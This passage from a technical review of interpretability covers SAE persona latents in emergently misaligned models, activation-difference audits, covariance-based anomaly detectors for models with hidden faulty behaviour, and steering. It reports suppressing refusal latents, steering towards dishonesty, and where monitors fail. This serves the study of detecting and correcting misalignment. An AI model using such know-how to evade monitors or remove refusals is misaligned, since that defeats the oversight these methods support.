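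Steering could also reduce misalignment. Subtracting one latent from the misaligned versions of Gemma 2 lowered the rate of misaligned answers to about 1%. In the version of Llama trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a latent for the assistant's role lowered the rate from 23% to 2%. But subtracting the latents that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it. A latent that can cause a behaviour is therefore not always the reason a particular model shows it. Wang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment could also be largely removed without using latents, by further fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples.

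A final experiment shows that an active persona latent isn't proof of misalignment. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated each of 23 latents, and fine-tuned the models on them. The targeted latent became more active in 21 of the 23 cases. But training on the human-written documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, even after the team cleaned up the documents and paired them with suitable prompts. It mostly made the answers incoherent. Training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same documents did cause misalignment, in up to 10% of answers. A developer who treated every increase in a persona latent as a sign of misalignment would probably get some false alarms.

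A persona can also be described by a subspace, which is a group of directions, instead of by latents. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts such a subspace before any misaligned version of the model exists, then tests its role by intervening on it, with random controls. This supports the idea that fine-tuning draws on something already in the model.

### Reading the average difference

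A developer can skip the SAE and simply subtract the average activation before fine-tuning from the average afterwards. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they computed

δⱼ = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation).

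This first-order statistic is surprisingly informative. To interpret it, the team inserted the vector into the model as it processed a simple prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". For a model that had learned to express a love of cats from training only on sequences of numbers, they included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding the vector to the activations during a conversation also made the models write text resembling their training data.

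The team then tested whether this information helps an investigator. They used GPT-5 to audit 33 fine-tuned models and work out what each one's fine-tuning was for. Twenty of the models had learned false facts, six were emergently misaligned, six played a game with a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model. One version of the auditor had the tokens and steered text, and could send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. The other had only the models' ordinary answers but could send 50 prompts.

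The auditor identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models with the internal evidence and for 39% without it, despite having ten times as many prompts in the latter case. It gave a detailed and mostly correct account for 30% of models with the evidence and 1% without. The internal evidence alone revealed bad training data or odd behaviour for three of the six emergently misaligned models.

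Internal tools helped in this audit, but the models may have been unusually easy to interpret. Minder and colleagues think the differences are a form of overfitting. Because all the training examples share a topic, the model can lower its loss by always representing that topic, even on unrelated text. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text during fine-tuning, the auditor could no longer reliably identify even the general topic. The kind of broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

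The same problem may affect the SAE results, because Wang and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on narrow data. Persona latents might be much harder to find after ordinary training. Even in the experiment with 5% bad examples, the other 95% came from the same subject, so the dataset was still narrow. Minder and colleagues compared their auditor only with one that had no internal evidence, so we don't know whether SAE latents would have helped it more. Wang and colleagues say that SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler methods did, but this is their impression, not a controlled comparison.

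Latents can also help to audit training data. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained an SAE on a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. For each latent, they compared its total strength on the answers people preferred, h⁺, with its strength on the answers people rejected, h⁻:

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where the constant C keeps rarely active latents from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the highest-scoring latents were to safety, and the researchers kept 32 of them. Reversing the labels on a small number of examples chosen with these latents made new reward models much worse at judging safety but hardly affected their judgement of ordinary chat. Removing the examples that scored lowest improved their safety judgements. The latents therefore identified examples that mattered for safety, but finding them required labels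 showing which answers people preferred.

### Looking for outliers with the covariance

Another approach is to learn what activations look like when the model behaves well, and flag any that look different. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance. If trusted activations have mean μ and covariance Σ, the distance of a new activation x is

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The inverse covariance makes a deviation count for more in a direction where trusted activations rarely vary. Suppose one coordinate reflects how firmly a model asserts something and another how firmly it believes it. On trusted answers both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so

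Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]  and  Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.19) × [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]].

An answer at (2, 2) is a firm assertion of a firm belief. Its squared distance is (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19, or about 4.2, so its distance is about 2.1. An answer at (2, −2) is a firm assertion of something the model disbelieves. Its squared distance is (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 80, so its distance is about 8.9. Both points have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, and each coordinate is equally unusual by itself, so the second answer stands out only because of how its coordinates combine.

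The Mahalanobis distance also avoids the problem that Cain raised about stretched coordinates. If an invertible matrix D transforms every activation, the covariance becomes DΣDᵀ, which cancels the change in the activations and leaves the distance the same. But like whitening, the distance can give too much weight to noise.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) applied this distance to language models. The models answered correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and used a faulty rule when it mentioned "Bob". The detector learned only from Alice's easy questions and had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The vector x contained the outputs of probes at every layer.

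Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the task harder by using many names, so that a detector could not succeed just by recognising "Alice". They applied the distance directly to activations. The average AUROC was 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors of all kinds did very well on arithmetic, but on Llama's other tasks their average scores were between 0.42 and 0.53, which is chance or worse. Some of those failures are excusable, because Llama had not properly learned the faulty rule. But Llama had learned the rule for the city population and sentiment tasks, and the detectors mostly failed there too.

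On Llama, Johnston and colleagues also tried detectors based on SAE latents. One counted the active latents that had never been active on trusted examples. Its average AUROC was 0.737, compared with 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations, and the two methods' scores correlated at 0.99 across tasks and layers. In this test, it made almost no difference whether the detector used individual latents or a covariance matrix.

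This may be because both relied on the same first-order difference. Johnston and colleagues measured the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The covariance determines how unusual a given shift in the average is, but there seems to have been little to detect without such a shift.

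Johnston and colleagues got better results when they used the trusted covariance to whiten the activations, then looked for directions in which the unlabelled test data varied more than the trusted data. A score combining this excess variance with the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. This method has an advantage over the others because it can examine all the test data, including Bob's answers, before scoring any of it. It would suit a developer who can review a batch of past conversations, but not one who must catch the first bad answer as it happens.

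All these detectors flag unusual answers, which may be safe. An answer can be unusual because the question is hard or the topic is unfamiliar, so someone still has to work out why the detector flagged it. SAE latents might help, since a description of an unexpected latent is easier to interpret than a large distance.

### Refusal and groups of latents

Detecting a behaviour and changing it may require different units. Ivanov and colleagues argue that a model's functions depend on the collective geometry of its features. Their main evidence from language models is a study of refusal that, they say, had to suppress 2,538 SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B. That study, *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025), found 2,538 different latents across 861 harmful prompts, so the figure is not the number needed to change one answer. The corresponding total for Llama 3.1 8B was only 110.

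The study does contain better evidence against treating latents separately. Some initially inactive latents became active once others were suppressed, and kept the model refusing. Researchers who removed one latent at a time could conclude that none of them mattered.

Other studies of refusal also point to groups, but smaller ones. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found small sets of latents that strongly affect refusal, though it acknowledges that keeping the sets small may have left out others. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found that one group of latents in Gemma 2 9B mainly affected refusals of harmful requests and another mainly affected refusals on prompts about the model itself, while random groups had no effect. The second group mostly changed the wording of responses, as the model replaced formal refusals with deflections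 but revealed little more than before.

### How a latent's effect depends on the context

Removing a latent always changes the activation in the same direction, but later layers may turn that change into different outputs for different prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistent these effects are. The researchers removed one active latent at a time from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, in up to 64 contexts, and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed.

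For each latent, this gives one vector of changes per context. After scaling the vectors to length 1 and stacking them as the rows of a table V, the researchers computed the Gram matrix

K = VVᵀ.

If a latent has the same effect everywhere, every entry of K is 1. If its effects in different contexts are unrelated, the off-diagonal entries are close to 0. The eigenvalues show whether effects that vary still lie within a few dimensions. Here a second-order matrix tests an individual latent by comparing its effects instead of its activations.

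Consistent effects were very rare. Across three SAE designs, 10,632 latents connected with the countries of cities had enough data for the test. Only 25 had effects that mostly pointed in one direction. Between 14% and 36% of the latents, depending on the design, had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several dimensions. Of 239 selected latents that were active during tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, only three had effects in a single direction.

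Yet small groups of latents mattered a lot. In one task, the model had to find certain words in a prompt and give their label. Removing nine latents from a TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 94% on average.

These results don't rule out individual latents as units of explanation. A latent that helps the model copy a word should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so we would expect even a latent with one function to affect tokens inconsistently. The toxic persona latent probably also raises the scores of different words in answers about money and answers about health, even though both kinds of answer are malicious. Whether a latent has a consistent effect therefore depends on whether we measure tokens or behaviour. Hoang and colleagues measured only tokens, in one small model and on tasks unrelated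 to safety. Their results are still a warning for developers, because a good description of a latent doesn't tell them what will happen when they change it.

### From a second-order matrix to a steering direction

Another way to steer a model starts with labels and a second-order matrix, and ends with individual directions. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, train a nonlinear classifier f to predict whether an activation contains a concept, using as few as 64 labelled prompts. They then measure how the classifier's output responds to small changes in each activation. The gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction that raises the output fastest. The average gradient outer product is

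M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

M has the same form as a second-moment matrix, but it averages products of gradient entries instead of products of activation values. Its leading eigenvectors are therefore the directions that most affect the classifier, and these may differ from the directions in which the activations vary most.

For a linear probe f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w everywhere. M is then wwᵀ, and its leading eigenvector is the probe's own direction. The method adds something only when the classifier is nonlinear. Take the earlier example, in which one coordinate is 1 or −1 for honest answers and 3 or −3 for lies, and add a second coordinate that is irrelevant. A classifier that uses f(x) = x₁² has the gradient (2x₁, 0). This averages zero over the four cases, but the average of its square does not:

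M = [[20, 0], [0, 0]].

The leading eigenvector is (1, 0), so the method finds the relevant axis even though honest answers and lies have the same mean.

In practice, Beaglehole and colleagues repeat the process several times. Their classifier compares a new activation x with each training activation z, using the distance

√((x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)).

This is like the Mahalanobis distance, with M in place of the inverse covariance. In the first round M is the identity, so all directions count equally. In later rounds, the directions that influenced the previous classifier's output count more.

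The monitoring method uses the leading eigenvectors from every layer as inputs to a final classifier. The table compares the best method that uses M at some stage with the best method that uses only linear classifiers. It shows their accuracy in percent on four tests related to hallucination, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The last test is to identify which of six types of hallucination-prone question a user has asked.

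| Test | Best with M | Best linear |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 93.8 ± 0.2 | 93.5 ± 0.2 |
| HaluEval, general | 84.6 ± 0.5 | 84.0 ± 0.4 |
| FAVA | 68.4 ± 4.0 | 66.1 ± 3.8 |
| HaluEval-Wild | 70.2 ± 5.3 | 68.6 ± 5.7 |

The method using M came first each time, but by no more than 2.3 points, and the two largest gains are smaller than the variation in the results. As with the harmful-request probes, linear directions already capture most of what these classifiers can use.

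To steer a model, Beaglehole and colleagues add a multiple of the leading eigenvector to the activations at each layer. They steered models towards different languages, poetic styles and dishonesty, and combined several of these by adding their vectors. Their method uses the second-order matrix to find a direction and then uses that direction to change the model's behaviour, so the two kinds of unit can be stages of one method.

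However, a quadratic pattern can be easy to detect and still be impossible to control by adding one fixed vector. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, because (1, 0) and (−1, 0) describe the same axis. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) chooses the sign that makes the reading along the vector correlate positively with the concept. In the example of honest answers and lies, that correlation is zero, so this rule doesn't determine a sign. Neither sign would work anyway. Adding 2 to the first coordinate turns an honest "yes" at 1 into a lie at 3, but turns an honest "no" at −1 into an honest "yes" at 1.

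The success of steering can depend heavily on which token a direction is extracted from. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested 512 concepts on Llama 3.1 8B, including fears, moods and personas. They extracted each direction from one of the formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. With method M for both fears and moods, directions from the first of these tokens worked for 75% of fears, and those from the third for 10%. For moods, directions from the third token worked 99% of the time, and those from the first 73%.

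Choosing the token at each layer by its attention to the words describing the concept raised overall success from 49% to 78%. Changing the labels and the choice of layers as well raised it to about 95%. One failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a usable direction for a concept. The improvement doesn't show that second-order methods steer better, because the choice of token had similar effects whether the directions came from subtracting averages, principal component analysis or regression.
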